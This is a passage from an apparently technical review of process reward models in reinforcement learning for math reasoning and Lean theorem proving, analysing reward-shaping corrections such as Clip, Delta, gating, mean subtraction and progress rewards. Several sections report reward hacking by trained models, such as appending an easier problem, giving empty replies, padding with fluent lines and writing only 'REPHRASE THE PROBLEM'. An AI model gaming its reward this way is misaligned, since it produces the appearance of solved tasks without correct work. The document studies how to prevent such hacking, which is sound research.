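The Skywork PRM's scores hardly change in response to a false assumption, and the Qwen PRM scores a solution almost as highly without the question. Song, Song and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, where a PRM gave 0.973 to a step requiring x to be at least 5 and at most −5. They attribute such scores to stylistic features that annotators tend to reward. Tiwari and colleagues also found that text optimised to raise the score could push the small Skywork PRM's score above 0.9 on flawed solutions, while the Qwen PRM was resistant.

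The training runs show that a PRM's reward can rise without accuracy improving, but they don't show what either PRM would do alongside an outcome reward. The policy was also too weak for the problems, and it gave so few correct answers that even a perfect reward would give GRPO almost nothing to learn from. Tiwari and colleagues did not report a run with outcome rewards alone, so the low accuracy by itself is weak evidence against the PRMs. They recommend combining process rewards with checks on the outcome, and testing a PRM in a training run before relying on it.

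### Does a more accurate PRM train a better model?

Researchers usually measure a PRM's accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first mistake, if there was one. A PRM's F1 score on this benchmark is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. Rahman and colleagues list F1 scores of 36.4 for the small Skywork PRM, 56.5 for a Qwen model trained on PRM800K, and 67.5 for the best of their own PRMs.

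Their PRMs are generative, meaning they write their judgements as text. One version gives a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. The other also writes an explanation before each verdict. Rahman and colleagues trained both without reference answers. For labels, they had another model check each step 16 times independently and took the majority vote. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the PRM's final verdict as the only reward.

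| Reward | PRM's F1 on ProcessBench | Model's average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 34.5% |
| Answer checked against the known one | – | 43.9% |
| Verdict of the PRM without explanations | 67.5 | 44.1% |
| Verdict of the PRM with explanations | 65.7 | 47.4% |

A PRM can therefore replace the answer checker, at least when each response receives a single verdict. But the less accurate PRM trained the better model. The benchmarks include small sets such as AIME, so a difference of one percentage point means little. However, the lead over the answer checker remains when accuracy is averaged over 16 attempts per problem (about 45% against 41%).

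These runs succeeded only with strict format rules. Without them, the model learned to attempt the given problem and then append a different one that it could solve. The PRMs scored the appended problem and gave the response full marks, while accuracy on AIME and MATH-500 fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues fixed this score error without changing the PRM, by allowing only one answer per response and no text after it.

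A generative PRM doesn't remove combination errors either. In one experiment, *FAPO* (2025) rewarded the proportion of steps that were correct before the first detected error. The model improved faster than the baseline at first, but then stalled because it tended to write out only some of its reasoning steps. Leaving out a doubtful step can raise this proportion even if the PRM never makes a mistake.

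*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* makes a closer comparison between two PRMs built from the same language model and the same PRM800K solutions. One was trained on the human labels, and the other on the language model's own probabilities that each step was correct, calculated for a batch of solutions together. They were about equally good at picking the best of eight finished solutions, with average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%.

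Only the human-labelled PRM led to the empty replies described in the previous section when it was used as a reward. The two models that trained with the unsupervised PRM without hacking it also did better than with outcome rewards alone. Averaged over three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 47.3% against 43.2%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 54.3% against 52.6%.

To find the cause, the researchers trained a third PRM with the ordinary supervised method but on the unsupervised PRM's labels. Qwen2.5-7B no longer learned to give empty replies, but hacked this PRM by writing the whole solution as one long step. The type of hack therefore seems to depend more on the pattern of the labels than on the training method, although this test covered only one model. The paper concludes that a reward model's accuracy only partly indicates how useful it is.

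### PRMs that change during training

A PRM's accuracy also depends on the text it scores. Training shifts the policy's output towards text that the PRM was not trained on and reinforces mistakes that the PRM scores highly, so those mistakes become more common. In another design by Rahman and colleagues, the model wrote more and more steps, and the PRM, which performed poorly on long solutions, marked few of those steps wrong.

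Updating the PRM as the policy changes can reduce such score errors. In each round of *rePIRL* (2026), the policy writes several solutions per problem, the PRM trains on these together with expert solutions, and the policy then trains on the new scores. The method still averages the process rewards instead of summing them when it trains the PRM, to limit reward hacking. An accurate PRM would still give padding full marks after updating, because the padding is still true.

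RL-Tango trains a verifier and a policy together, and its results show that joint training can work. It averages 49.5% accuracy on the five benchmarks for which Rahman and colleagues quote its results, compared with 48.9% for their best fixed PRM and 45.2% for the answer checker. These figures come from different papers, so they don't establish that updating the verifier is better than keeping it fixed. RL-Tango also uses known answers, as PRIME does.

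The judge and the policy can go wrong together if the reward depends on nothing outside the training loop. Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding a response when its answer matched the most common one among 16 samples, so the standard changed as the policy did. Accuracy at first matched that of the run trained with the answer checker, but it collapsed after 150 steps because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

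### Steps checked by a proof assistant

Formal mathematics comes closer to eliminating score error. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in its own language. A Lean proof is a sequence of tactics, which are commands that each reduce the current goal to simpler ones. Lean reports which tactics fail.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned these reports into step rewards.

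| Tactic | Reward |
|---|---|
| Any tactic in a proof that Lean accepts | 1 |
| Sound tactic before the first error in a failed proof | −0.05 |
| First failing tactic, and every tactic after it | −0.1 |

A sound tactic gets a positive reward only if the whole proof succeeds, so a true but useless step can't get one by itself. The tactic's advantage is its reward minus the share of attempts at the same theorem that succeeded. If two of four attempts succeed, the advantage is 0.5 for a tactic in a successful proof and −0.55 or −0.60 for one in a failed proof, depending on Lean's check of that tactic. Most of this signal comes from the outcome, since Lean's check changes it by only 0.05. Kim and Yun add the advantage to the first token of each tactic, on top of the usual GRPO advantage for the complete proof.

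They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 10,000 theorems. The table shows the percentage of test theorems on two standard benchmarks for which at least one of 64 attempts succeeded.

| Training reward | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Outcome only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
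| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

The combined reward matched or beat the outcome reward in every column, but its largest gain was 1.3 percentage points, and results typically varied by about half a point between repeats. Proofs did not get longer. Tactic rewards alone gave little or no improvement, even though a program had checked every step.

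Kim and Yun also ran the most direct test of combination error. They kept Lean's verdicts, so the step labels were equally accurate in both runs, but credited each tactic with the rewards of later tactics as well as its own, as an ordinary reward-to-go does. Training became less stable, and STP-Lean's result on MiniF2F fell from 59.2% to 57.5%, slightly below its result with outcome rewards alone.

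Lean checks whether a tactic is sound, not whether it helps. In one failed attempt at a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the trained model substituted nine pairs of numbers into an equation for an unknown function, and Lean accepted all nine. The model then called a tactic for linear integer arithmetic, which cannot handle a statement about an unknown function. Only this last call counted as an error, although the whole approach was unproductive.

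The reward also has a smaller gap. If Lean needs more than 15 seconds to check a proof, every tactic in it gets zero, which is better than the penalty for a failure that Lean finds within the limit. Kim and Yun do not report any model exploiting this.

They relate their rewards to potential-based shaping, but call it a "normative model" and claim no guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. In the ideal version, the potential is the probability that the model can complete the current partial proof. They do not estimate this probability, but they show that the rewards along any single proof are changes in some potential, which they construct backwards, starting from zero at the end of the proof.

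Like the running total in the third section, this construction works for any step rewards, but it moves the leftover term from the end of the proof to the beginning. A valid proof with five tactics would give the theorem statement a potential of −5, and one with ten tactics would give it −10. A potential function can assign only one number to each state, so the 1999 theorem does not apply, and Kim and Yun are right not to claim its guarantee. Even if the rewards were summed, the optimal proof would still be valid, because with the outcome reward included, every valid proof would return at least 2 and no failed proof more than 0. Among valid proofs, however, the longest would have the highest return.

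## Which corrections keep correct answers optimal?

If accurate step scores are not enough, the remaining option is to change how the training code turns them into rewards. The table applies several such corrections to the original scores of the four responses, with α = 1 and the outcome reward included. The last column gives the sense in which each correction preserves the outcome-optimal policy, from (a), the strictest, to (c), the most lenient. These classifications are based on the total reward for a complete response.

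| Correction | A | B | C | D | Sense preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (scores summed) | 2.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 0.95 | None |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | −0.55 | 0 | (c), if some correct solution loses less than 1/α |
| Delta | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 | (c), if α is below 1 |
| Clip, then Delta | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (c), if α is below 1.18 |
| Outcome gating | 2.7 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 | (c) |
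| Subtracting the response's mean score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (a) |
| ADOPS | 6.4 | 6.4 | just under 6.4 | 0.95 | (b) |

### Capping scores and taking differences

Gao and colleagues proposed Clip and Delta after summed scores had ruined their training runs. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

clipped score = min(r_k − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.85, a padding line that scores 0.9 gets no reward. A loses 0.05 for its second step, and C loses 0.55 for its mistake. In the response that had a return of 146.42, "Understand pattern" would get no reward and the word "ready" would lower the return by 0.73.

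Because Clip leaves no positive step rewards, it favours short responses. A correct solution whose steps all score 0.8 loses 0.05 per step, so at twenty steps it only ties with the empty remark D. At the weights that Gao and colleagues used, equivalent to α = 0.2, it would not tie with D until it reached a hundred steps. A PRM that badly misjudges sound steps is a greater danger. At the same weights, seven necessary steps that each score 0.1 would put a correct solution below D.

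Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing because the outcome reward already covers it. If the mistake in C is its fourth step, the third step gets 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the mistake gets 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. Every score except the first cancels in the sum, so the total process reward of any response with at least two steps is the score of its first step, and padding the response after that step cannot raise the total.

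If scores lie between 0 and 1, two process totals can differ by at most 1, so any α below 1 keeps correct answers optimal. But Delta still rewards some correct solutions more than others. One that opens with a safe remark scoring 0.95 has a higher return than one that opens with an unusual idea scoring 0.5, and one written as a single step earns no process reward.

Applying Clip first and then Delta leaves only the clipped score of the first step. In all four responses, the first step scores above the threshold, so each process total is zero. A response is penalized only if its first step scores below the threshold.

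Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with each correction, using the same set-up as their run with summed scores. The table shows accuracy on MATH after five epochs.

| Training reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Outcome plus Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Outcome plus Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Outcome plus both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The run with summed scores collapsed, but none of the corrected runs did. The gain over outcome rewards is much less certain. With greedy decoding, the combination leads by 0.86 points, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems.

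Results from five more models make a small gain more credible. The combination raised sampling accuracy on MATH for all six models, by an average of 1.2 points over outcome rewards alone. Greedy accuracy rose for five of the six, with an average gain of 0.4 points across all six. The chance that at least one of 16 samples was correct rose by only 0.1 points on average, so the models mostly became more reliable on problems they could already solve. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that PRMs have a less clear advantage over outcome-level rewards in reinforcement learning than in choosing among finished solutions.

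### Delta's rewards depend on the next step

The analysis so far covers only the total reward. Training code usually credits a step with its reward-to-go, which leaves out earlier rewards because a step normally cannot change them. Under Delta, however, a step can change the previous step's reward, because that reward includes the current step's score.

Suppose the model has written A's first step, which scores 0.9. It can finish immediately or first write a padding line that also scores 0.9. Both responses return 1.9 at α = 1, but their rewards fall on different steps.

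| | Reward of step 1 | Reward-to-go from step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Pad once, then finish | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The padding line lowers the first step's reward by 0.9 and raises its own reward-to-go by the same amount. Training at step 2 includes only the increase, so it favours the padding.

The reward-to-go from every step except the last is R + αr_k, where r_k is the step's own PRM score. Gao and colleagues derive this formula and present its independence from later process rewards as an advantage. But the total reward contains only the first step's score, so training that followed its gradient would use the PRM to judge only the first step. Training on the reward-to-go instead pushes each step towards a higher score of its own, as if the model received the raw process rewards but each step was credited only with its own.

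The shaping theorem does not cover Delta. Delta has the form of a change in potential, but the potential of each state is minus the score of the step the model writes next, so it depends on the action. Adding the potential back, as Wiewiora and colleagues proposed, would subtract r_k from the credit for step k, leaving only R. Delta's feedback on later steps therefore comes entirely from r_k, which a correct calculation would remove.

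If α is below 1, there is no KL penalty and length is limited, a fully trained model would still answer correctly. We can show this by working backwards from the length limit. If the model answers correctly whenever it still can, a step that keeps a correct answer within reach has a credit of at least 1, and a step that rules one out has a credit of at most α. However, the model would add padding to delay its last line as long as possible, because each padding line earns its own score and the last line earns none.

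The bias can be more harmful earlier in training. Suppose a sound step scores 0.5 and leaves a 30% chance of success, while a fluent but unhelpful one scores 0.95 and leaves a 10% chance. With a process weight of α = 1, their average credits are 0.80 and 1.05, so training favours the unhelpful step. At α = 0.2, the credits are 0.40 and 0.29, so training favours the sound step. The low process weight may therefore have protected the Delta run from this bias, although its accuracy figures do not show whether solutions grew longer.

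Clipping the scores first removes most of the incentive to pad, because a padding line that scores above the threshold is clipped to zero and so earns no more than finishing immediately. This may be why the combination did best with greedy decoding, but the differences between the runs are too small to confirm it.

### Paying for steps only when the answer is correct

Outcome gating multiplies the process reward by R, so a wrong response gets a total reward of 0 however well its steps score. If process rewards are never negative, every correct response gets at least 1. The guarantee in sense (c) therefore holds at any process weight, which makes gating the simplest of these corrections to get right.

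However, gating does not stop padding. With summed scores, B still returns 6.4, while A returns only 2.7. If GRPO samples A once, B twice and D once, the average return is about 3.9, so A gets a negative advantage even though it is correct.

*ReCode* (2025), a paper on code generation first released as *Posterior-GRPO*, scores the reasoning as a whole, so each extra step no longer adds its own reward. A response earns an outcome reward if its program runs correctly. A trained reward model also scores the reasoning between 0 and 1, but the response receives that score only if the program is correct. The response can also earn a reward for following the required format. The reward model may still give longer reasoning higher scores.

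Gating also gives GRPO a training signal when every sampled program works. With outcome rewards alone, every advantage in such a group would be zero, but differences in reasoning quality make some nonzero. However, GRPO rescales each group by its standard deviation. If all eight programs work, and half have a reasoning score of 0.90 and half 0.92, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for wrong and right answers in an evenly divided group. A trivial or mistaken preference can therefore have a large effect.

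Gating gives the model no reward when every sampled answer is wrong, which happens on the hard problems where feedback about partial progress could help most. *VeriGate* (2026) also uses the answer checker to control when step-level scores take effect, aiming to restore a useful signal without overriding the checker. Without such control, training directly on aggregated PRM scores raised those scores while the checker's scores stayed flat.

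Gated step rewards also depend on later steps, since no step earns anything unless the answer is correct. At B's last step, for example, a mistake would forfeit the whole return of 6.4, but the reward-to-go is only 1.9. The reward-to-go therefore understates how much a correct ending matters, but it is still higher for a correct ending than for a wrong one, which earns nothing. *ReCode* avoids the problem by giving each response a single reward.

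### Comparing wrong answers only with one another

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) proposes PROGRS, a less strict design that keeps some feedback on wrong answers. PROGRS gives each response one process score, roughly its average step score minus a penalty for fluctuation between neighbouring steps. It then subtracts the group's average process score for wrong responses from each wrong response's score, and leaves the scores of correct responses unchanged. Finally, it multiplies the result by a weight λ and adds it to the usual GRPO advantage for the outcome.

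In a group with both correct and wrong answers, the outcome part of the advantage is at least 2 higher for the correct ones. If process scores lie between 0 and 1, any λ below 2 therefore leaves every correct answer with a higher advantage than every wrong one.

Centring can still reward a wrong answer when every answer in the group is wrong. Suppose the model samples only C and D, whose average step scores are 0.825 and 0.95. After centring, C has −0.0625 and D has +0.0625, so training makes the empty remark more likely. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues give a real example of a fluent wrong solution, which assumed that four variables were equal and so found the wrong maximum. Its process score was 0.736 and the average for wrong answers in its group was 0.643, which left a bonus of 0.093. This bonus is much smaller than the original score, but it is still positive and would encourage the error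 if every other attempt also failed.

Centring changes the expected gradient, although PROGRS also argues that it only reduces noise, as a baseline does. A baseline must not depend on the action, but PROGRS subtracts the average only when the response is wrong. Subtracting 0.56, the measured average, from the reward for wrong answers has the same effect on the expected gradient as adding 0.56 to the reward for correct ones, so centring strengthens the outcome reward.

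Their results fit this explanation. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Training reward | Samples per prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 8 | 68.4% |
| Outcome only | 16 | 69.7% |
| Process scores without centring | 8 | 67.8% |
| PROGRS | 8 | 74.9% |
| Process scores centred on the mean of all responses | 4 | 63.8% |
| PROGRS | 4 | 74.1% |

Subtracting the mean of all responses also reduces noise, but it did about ten points worse than centring only the wrong answers, so noise reduction cannot explain the gain. A run with uncentred scores and a larger outcome reward would show how much of the gain comes from the stronger outcome signal.

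The method performed less consistently with a 7-billion-parameter model. With eight samples per prompt, it beat one of the outcome-only baselines on MATH-500 (81.5% to 77.3%) but lost to the same baseline on AMC23 (57.0% to 66.0%).

### Subtracting the mean score of the response

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, aim for a stricter guarantee. One of their two methods subtracts the mean score of the response from the score of every step:

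new reward of step k = r_k − (mean of all step scores in the response)

A's steps then earn +0.05 and −0.05, and B's steps all earn zero. In C, seven steps earn 0.075 each and the mistake earns −0.525. Every process total is zero, so the method meets the criterion on G from the third section and preserves the whole ranking of policies.

The method adapts generalized reward matching (GRM), which *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* introduced in 2024. GRM gives the agent any added reward as usual but also subtracts each one exactly once. The 2024 proof also requires that an added reward not depend on the agent's later actions and that GRM not subtract a reward before giving it. At any step, the only past rewards left to subtract are then ones the agent has already received, so its next action cannot change them.

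Mean subtraction breaks the condition on timing. In a ten-step response, the first step already pays back a tenth of the score that the tenth step will earn. Forbes and colleagues drop this condition deliberately and state that the optimal policy stays the same. For the total reward of a complete response, that is true. But mean subtraction has the same difficulty as Delta if training uses the reward-to-go, which for step k is now

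R + α × [ (k − 1) × (mean score of the response) − (sum of earlier scores) ]

The sum of earlier scores is already fixed when the model writes step k, so it acts as a baseline. But step k and the steps after it can still raise the mean score, so training rewards a high mean, and the weight of this hidden reward grows with every step.

Averaging step scores can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose the model has written ten steps that average 0.5. Finishing correctly with one more step that scores 0.5 leaves the average at 0.5, while writing ten fluent steps that score 1 each and giving a wrong answer raises it to 0.75.

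| Continuation | Mean score | Total reward | Reward-to-go from step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, correct | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten fluent lines, wrong | 0.75 | 0 | 2.5 |

The total reward is higher for the correct ending, but with α = 1, training at step 11 would favour the wrong one. In this example, the correct ending would have the higher credit only if α were below 0.4.

Crediting every step with the response's total reward, as GRPO usually does, removes the bias. But mean subtraction makes the process rewards add up to zero, so every step then receives only R and the PRM has no influence. If steps are credited differently, mean subtraction can bring back an incentive that the zero total seemed to rule out.

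Subtracting each score one step later avoids this. In that version of GRM, which the 2024 paper also describes, each step's reward is its own score minus the previous one, except that the last step's own score is left out. This is almost the mirror image of Delta. The reward-to-go from step k is R − αr_{k−1}, and the model cannot change r_{k−1} when it writes step k. This version gives the same reward as using PRM scores as a potential that ends at zero, as in the second section.

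### Intervening only when the order would change

The other method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), was first used in video games. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for exploring. This bonus can distract an agent from scoring.

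Earlier corrections removed the distraction but also hindered learning. A version of GRM that subtracts the whole bonus at the end of an episode never scored a point. This was partly because of the discount factor γ, since the final subtraction has to grow to make up for discounting. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, it would be about 23,000 times the discounted sum of the bonuses. Subtracting each bonus one step later worked better but still did worse than the unmodified bonus. Language-model training with γ = 1 avoids the growing subtraction.

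Another correction steadily reduced the bonus's weight to zero by the middle of training, leaving only the game's own points as the reward. This guarantees the right objective at the end, but as the bonus disappeared, performance fell sharply and never recovered.

ADOPS adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would change which actions are best. It lowers the bonus for a worse action just enough to keep that action worse, and raises the bonus for a good action if that action would otherwise rank below a worse one. Every version that Forbes and colleagues tested scored higher than the unmodified bonus, and the clearest improvement came from a version that phased in the adjustments during training. The proof assumes that estimates of future rewards are accurate and that training never settles on a policy that changing a single action in one state would clearly improve.

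For language models, Forbes and colleagues replace these estimates with a comparison between finished responses. Taking each response as a whole, the rule works as follows at α = 1:

- A correct response receives the return of the correct response with the highest process total.
- A wrong response keeps its own return, unless that would match or exceed the best correct return. In that case, it receives slightly less than the best correct return.

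The highest process total among correct responses is B's 5.4, so A and B both have a return of 6.4. C's return falls from 6.6 to 6.4 − ε, where ε is a small positive number, and D's stays at 0.95. The set of optimal policies is the same as under the outcome reward, which satisfies sense (b), although C still ranks far above D.

If ε is tiny, this guarantee offers little protection. In a GRPO group with one copy of each response, A, B and C would all have an advantage of about +0.58, so the update would encourage C, the fluent wrong answer, as strongly as the correct ones. With a KL penalty and a reference model that writes all four equally often, the optimal policy would give C about a third of the time. A larger ε would fix both problems. Applying the rule again at later steps might also lower C's return, but Forbes and colleagues do not explain how adjustments at successive steps combine.

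### A test on 84,000 labelled responses

Forbes and colleagues measured how often the corrections matter using the VersaPRM dataset. It contains about 84,000 responses to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. Each line of reasoning is labeled 1 if good and −1 if poor. For each question, they added the process rewards to the outcome reward and checked which responses had the highest return.

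| Reward | Wrong, but has the highest return | Correct, but does not have the highest return |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, summed | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| GRM (mean subtraction) | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of all responses, of which 52.2% were correct, so summed scores put about 86% of the correct responses below first place. Many of those may have lost only to another correct response, as A loses to B, which breaks sense (b) but not (c). The 3.2%, about 2,700 responses, is a better measure of the incentive to answer wrongly.

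The process weight of 1 puts Delta at a disadvantage in this comparison, where its 13.5% looks worse. With labels of 1 and −1, a correct response of several lines has a return of 2 or 0, and a wrong one has a return of 1 or −1. A wrong response with a good first line can therefore beat a correct one with a poor first line. This could not happen at any process weight below 0.5, and Gao and colleagues used the equivalent of 0.2.

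The 13.5% also can't all be wrong responses that beat correct ones. Only about 500 correct responses in the whole dataset fell below first place, so wrong responses beat correct ones on at most about 500 questions. At roughly 15 responses each, those questions have about 7,500 responses in total, but Delta put about 11,300 wrong responses in first place. The rest must be tied with correct responses or come from questions for which the dataset has no correct response.

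The zeros for GRM and ADOPS follow from their formulas. GRM's process rewards always cancel, so training with no PRM would have produced the same zeros. The test compares only the totals of finished responses, so it could not have detected the reward-to-go problem with mean subtraction. Forbes and colleagues published these results in a three-page extended abstract. They announce proofs but do not include them, and they report no training run. No full paper appears to have followed.

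## Is it safe to reward progress towards a correct answer?

A progress reward scores each step by how much the step changes the chance of a correct answer. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues measure this chance with a second policy, the prover μ, which finishes the solution many times from the same prefix. A step's reward is therefore its advantage under the prover.

A step that only restates the question doesn't change the prover's chance of reaching a correct answer, so it earns no reward. A mistake lowers that chance and earns a negative reward. Adding up these rewards over the whole response preserves the optimal policy, but crediting each step only with its own progress, as Setlur and colleagues do, can change it.

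### Adding up the progress

Suppose the process total is the sum of all the progress in a response, and the last success rate in the sum is the true outcome, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every rate in between cancels, which leaves R − V^μ(x), where V^μ(x) is the prover's success rate from the prompt x. The return is then

R + α( R − V^μ(x) ) = (1 + α)R − αV^μ(x)

The table gives invented success rates for the four responses, starting at the prompt, with α = 1.

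| Response | Prover's success rate after each step | Total progress | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and short | 0.5, 0.7, 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B, correct and padded | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C, wrong and fluent | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| D, empty | 0.5, 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The ranking of all policies stays the same, which is sense (a), and it would do so with any prover, however bad. The final potential here is R and not zero, but that only adds a second copy of the outcome reward. (Under a KL penalty, the second copy acts like a larger outcome reward.)

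The guarantee holds only if the last success rate is the true outcome. If a trained verifier predicts that rate instead, its errors no longer cancel, and a wrong answer can have the highest return when its predicted rate exceeds that of every correct answer by more than 1/α.

*TACO* (2026), a method for models that use tools, rewards a single change of this kind. It probes the model for an answer before and after a tool call and uses the difference in correctness as the reward. The paper cites the 1999 theorem but calls it a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end guarantee, because the method applies the reward to whole responses under GRPO's normalisation and the probe only approximates the value of a state. Another gap is that the model's own reasoning affects the score before the call, so the difference is not a constant and the model could raise it by doing worse before the call.

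### Crediting each step only with its own progress

Setlur and colleagues do not credit a step with later progress. Their policy gradient multiplies ∇log π(a|s) by

Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)

where Q^π is the model's own chance of success after the step and A^μ is the progress that the step makes under the prover. They obtain this formula by holding the distribution of visited states fixed at that of the current policy. The gradient of the process reward then ignores the effect of a step on which states the model reaches later, so nothing telescopes.

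Suppose a model can continue a solution with an unusual idea, which it always carries through correctly, or with a standard method, which it gets right 80% of the time. The prover handles the standard method well and the unusual idea badly. When it continues from the solution as it stood before either step, it succeeds half the time.

| | Unusual idea | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Model's success rate after the step | 1 | 0.8 |
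| Prover's success rate after the step | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Progress under the prover | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Credit with the step's own progress, α = 1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Credit with all later progress as well, α = 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

If each step is credited only for its own progress, the standard method gets more credit than the unusual idea, and for any α above 1/3, training settles on 80% accuracy when 100% was possible. Counting later progress as well corrects the ranking, because a model that completes the unusual idea regains all the credit it lost because of the prover.

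The example depends on the model being unable to exceed 80% accuracy with the standard method, perhaps because the method requires a calculation that the network cannot learn to do reliably. If the model could learn to always finish that method correctly, both steps would lead to 100% accuracy and the preference would do no harm.

For text with a length limit, exact success rates and no limit on what the model can learn, this kind of credit keeps correct answers optimal at any α. A step that makes a correct answer impossible leaves the prover with a success rate of zero, so it can never earn more credit for progress than a step that keeps a correct answer possible. Reasoning backwards from the length limit shows that a fully trained model always keeps a correct answer possible and eventually gives one, which is sense (c). Delta has a similar local form, but it favours delaying the last line.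 Progress credit gives no reason to delay, because the last line of a correct solution raises the prover's success rate to 1.

A trained verifier removes this protection because it can predict a fair chance of success after a step that has ruined the solution. Training then favours that step over a sound one if the verifier overestimates its chance of success, relative to the sound step's, by more than 1/α. This holds even if the model would always succeed after the sound step. Setlur and colleagues used α = 5 for their smaller model and α = 3 for their larger one, so relative errors just above 0.2 and 0.33 would be enough.

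### The training runs

Despite this, when they trained two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on MATH, both had test accuracy more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone. Training also reached the outcome-only accuracy about six times as fast. Most values of α between 0.5 and 6 gave some improvement, so the result did not depend on one particular value. Responses were limited to 512 tokens, which left little room for the padding that appeared in other runs.

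The sixfold gain is measured in training iterations and excludes the compute used for the verifier. To train a verifier, Setlur and colleagues labelled more than 300,000 prefixes for each policy and estimated each label from 20 continuations, which comes to about 6 million continuations per policy. By comparison, the smaller model's training run had 10,000 iterations with a batch size of 32, or about 320,000 responses.

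The prover μ has to differ from the model in training. If μ is the model itself, the credit becomes (1 + α)Q^π(s, a) − αV^π(s). The last term is a baseline, so the expected update is just the update from outcome rewards alone multiplied by 1 + α.

Rewarding absolute success rates (Q^μ) instead of advantages (A^μ) failed in practice. With a strong prover, the model learned to begin every response with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This line gets a high score without making progress, as happens with hard labels from a strong completer. Setlur and colleagues write that such models only rephrase the question without solving it. That is slightly too strong, because one of the four responses they print reaches the right answer, 5n + 10 for the sum of five consecutive integers starting at n.

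The two rewards differ by V^μ(s), which does not depend on the step, so their expected gradients are the same and a different optimum cannot explain this failure. Setlur and colleagues describe the result as a local optimum and say that the advantage reduces noise. A plausible mechanism is that, with a strong prover, almost every sampled step gets a large positive score, so each update makes whatever the model wrote more likely. These effects cancel on average, but in small batches they can make the model settle on one harmless opening before it has tried enough alternatives.

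### Why the prover should be neither too weak nor too strong

A prover that fails from every prefix or succeeds from every prefix shows no progress at any step, so a useful prover must be somewhere in between. One option is to give the model K attempts and count a success if any of them is correct. If the model succeeds with probability q after a step, this best-of-K prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. The table compares a step after which the model succeeds 10% of the time with one after which it succeeds 30% of the time.

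| Attempts K | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Allowing four attempts doubles the difference between the steps, while allowing 32 almost eliminates it. Four attempts also worked best for the 2-billion-parameter model when Setlur and colleagues used progress to guide a search instead of training.

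In a toy training experiment, the model had to produce a hidden five-token sequence somewhere in a ten-token response. The prover's advantages could be computed almost exactly, which rules out verifier error. Each policy's strength was set by a single number, with higher values giving more weight to the next correct token. The model started at a strength of 5, and only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped. With a prover of strength 10, the model reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations, while outcome rewards alone were ineffective.

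In the Gemma runs, the best prover for both models was the 2-billion-parameter model from before reinforcement learning. Both trained models soon became stronger than this prover but kept improving. A prover can therefore be useful without being better at solving problems than the model it helps train.

It matters whether the prover and the model rank the steps the same way. A theorem by Setlur and colleagues gives a lower bound on the improvement from one small update. The bound grows with the variance of the prover's progress across the model's possible steps, and shrinks when the prover and the model rank the steps very differently. The two-step example contradicts this bound. Suppose the model takes each step half the time and its success rates of 1 and 0.8 stay fixed. The variance of the prover's progress is 0.09 and the agreement term, the average of A^μ × A^π, is −0.03. The bound is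 proportional to their sum, 0.06, so it implies that accuracy rises. But the update makes the worse step more likely, and accuracy falls.

The cause is a reversed sign in the printed proof, where it replaces the normalising constant by its lower bound. For a choice at a single state, the improvement from a small update is instead proportional to

Var(A^π) + α Cov(A^π, A^μ)

In the example, this is 0.01 − 0.03, which is negative. A prover that distinguishes sharply between steps therefore speeds up learning only if it tends to prefer the steps after which the model itself does better.

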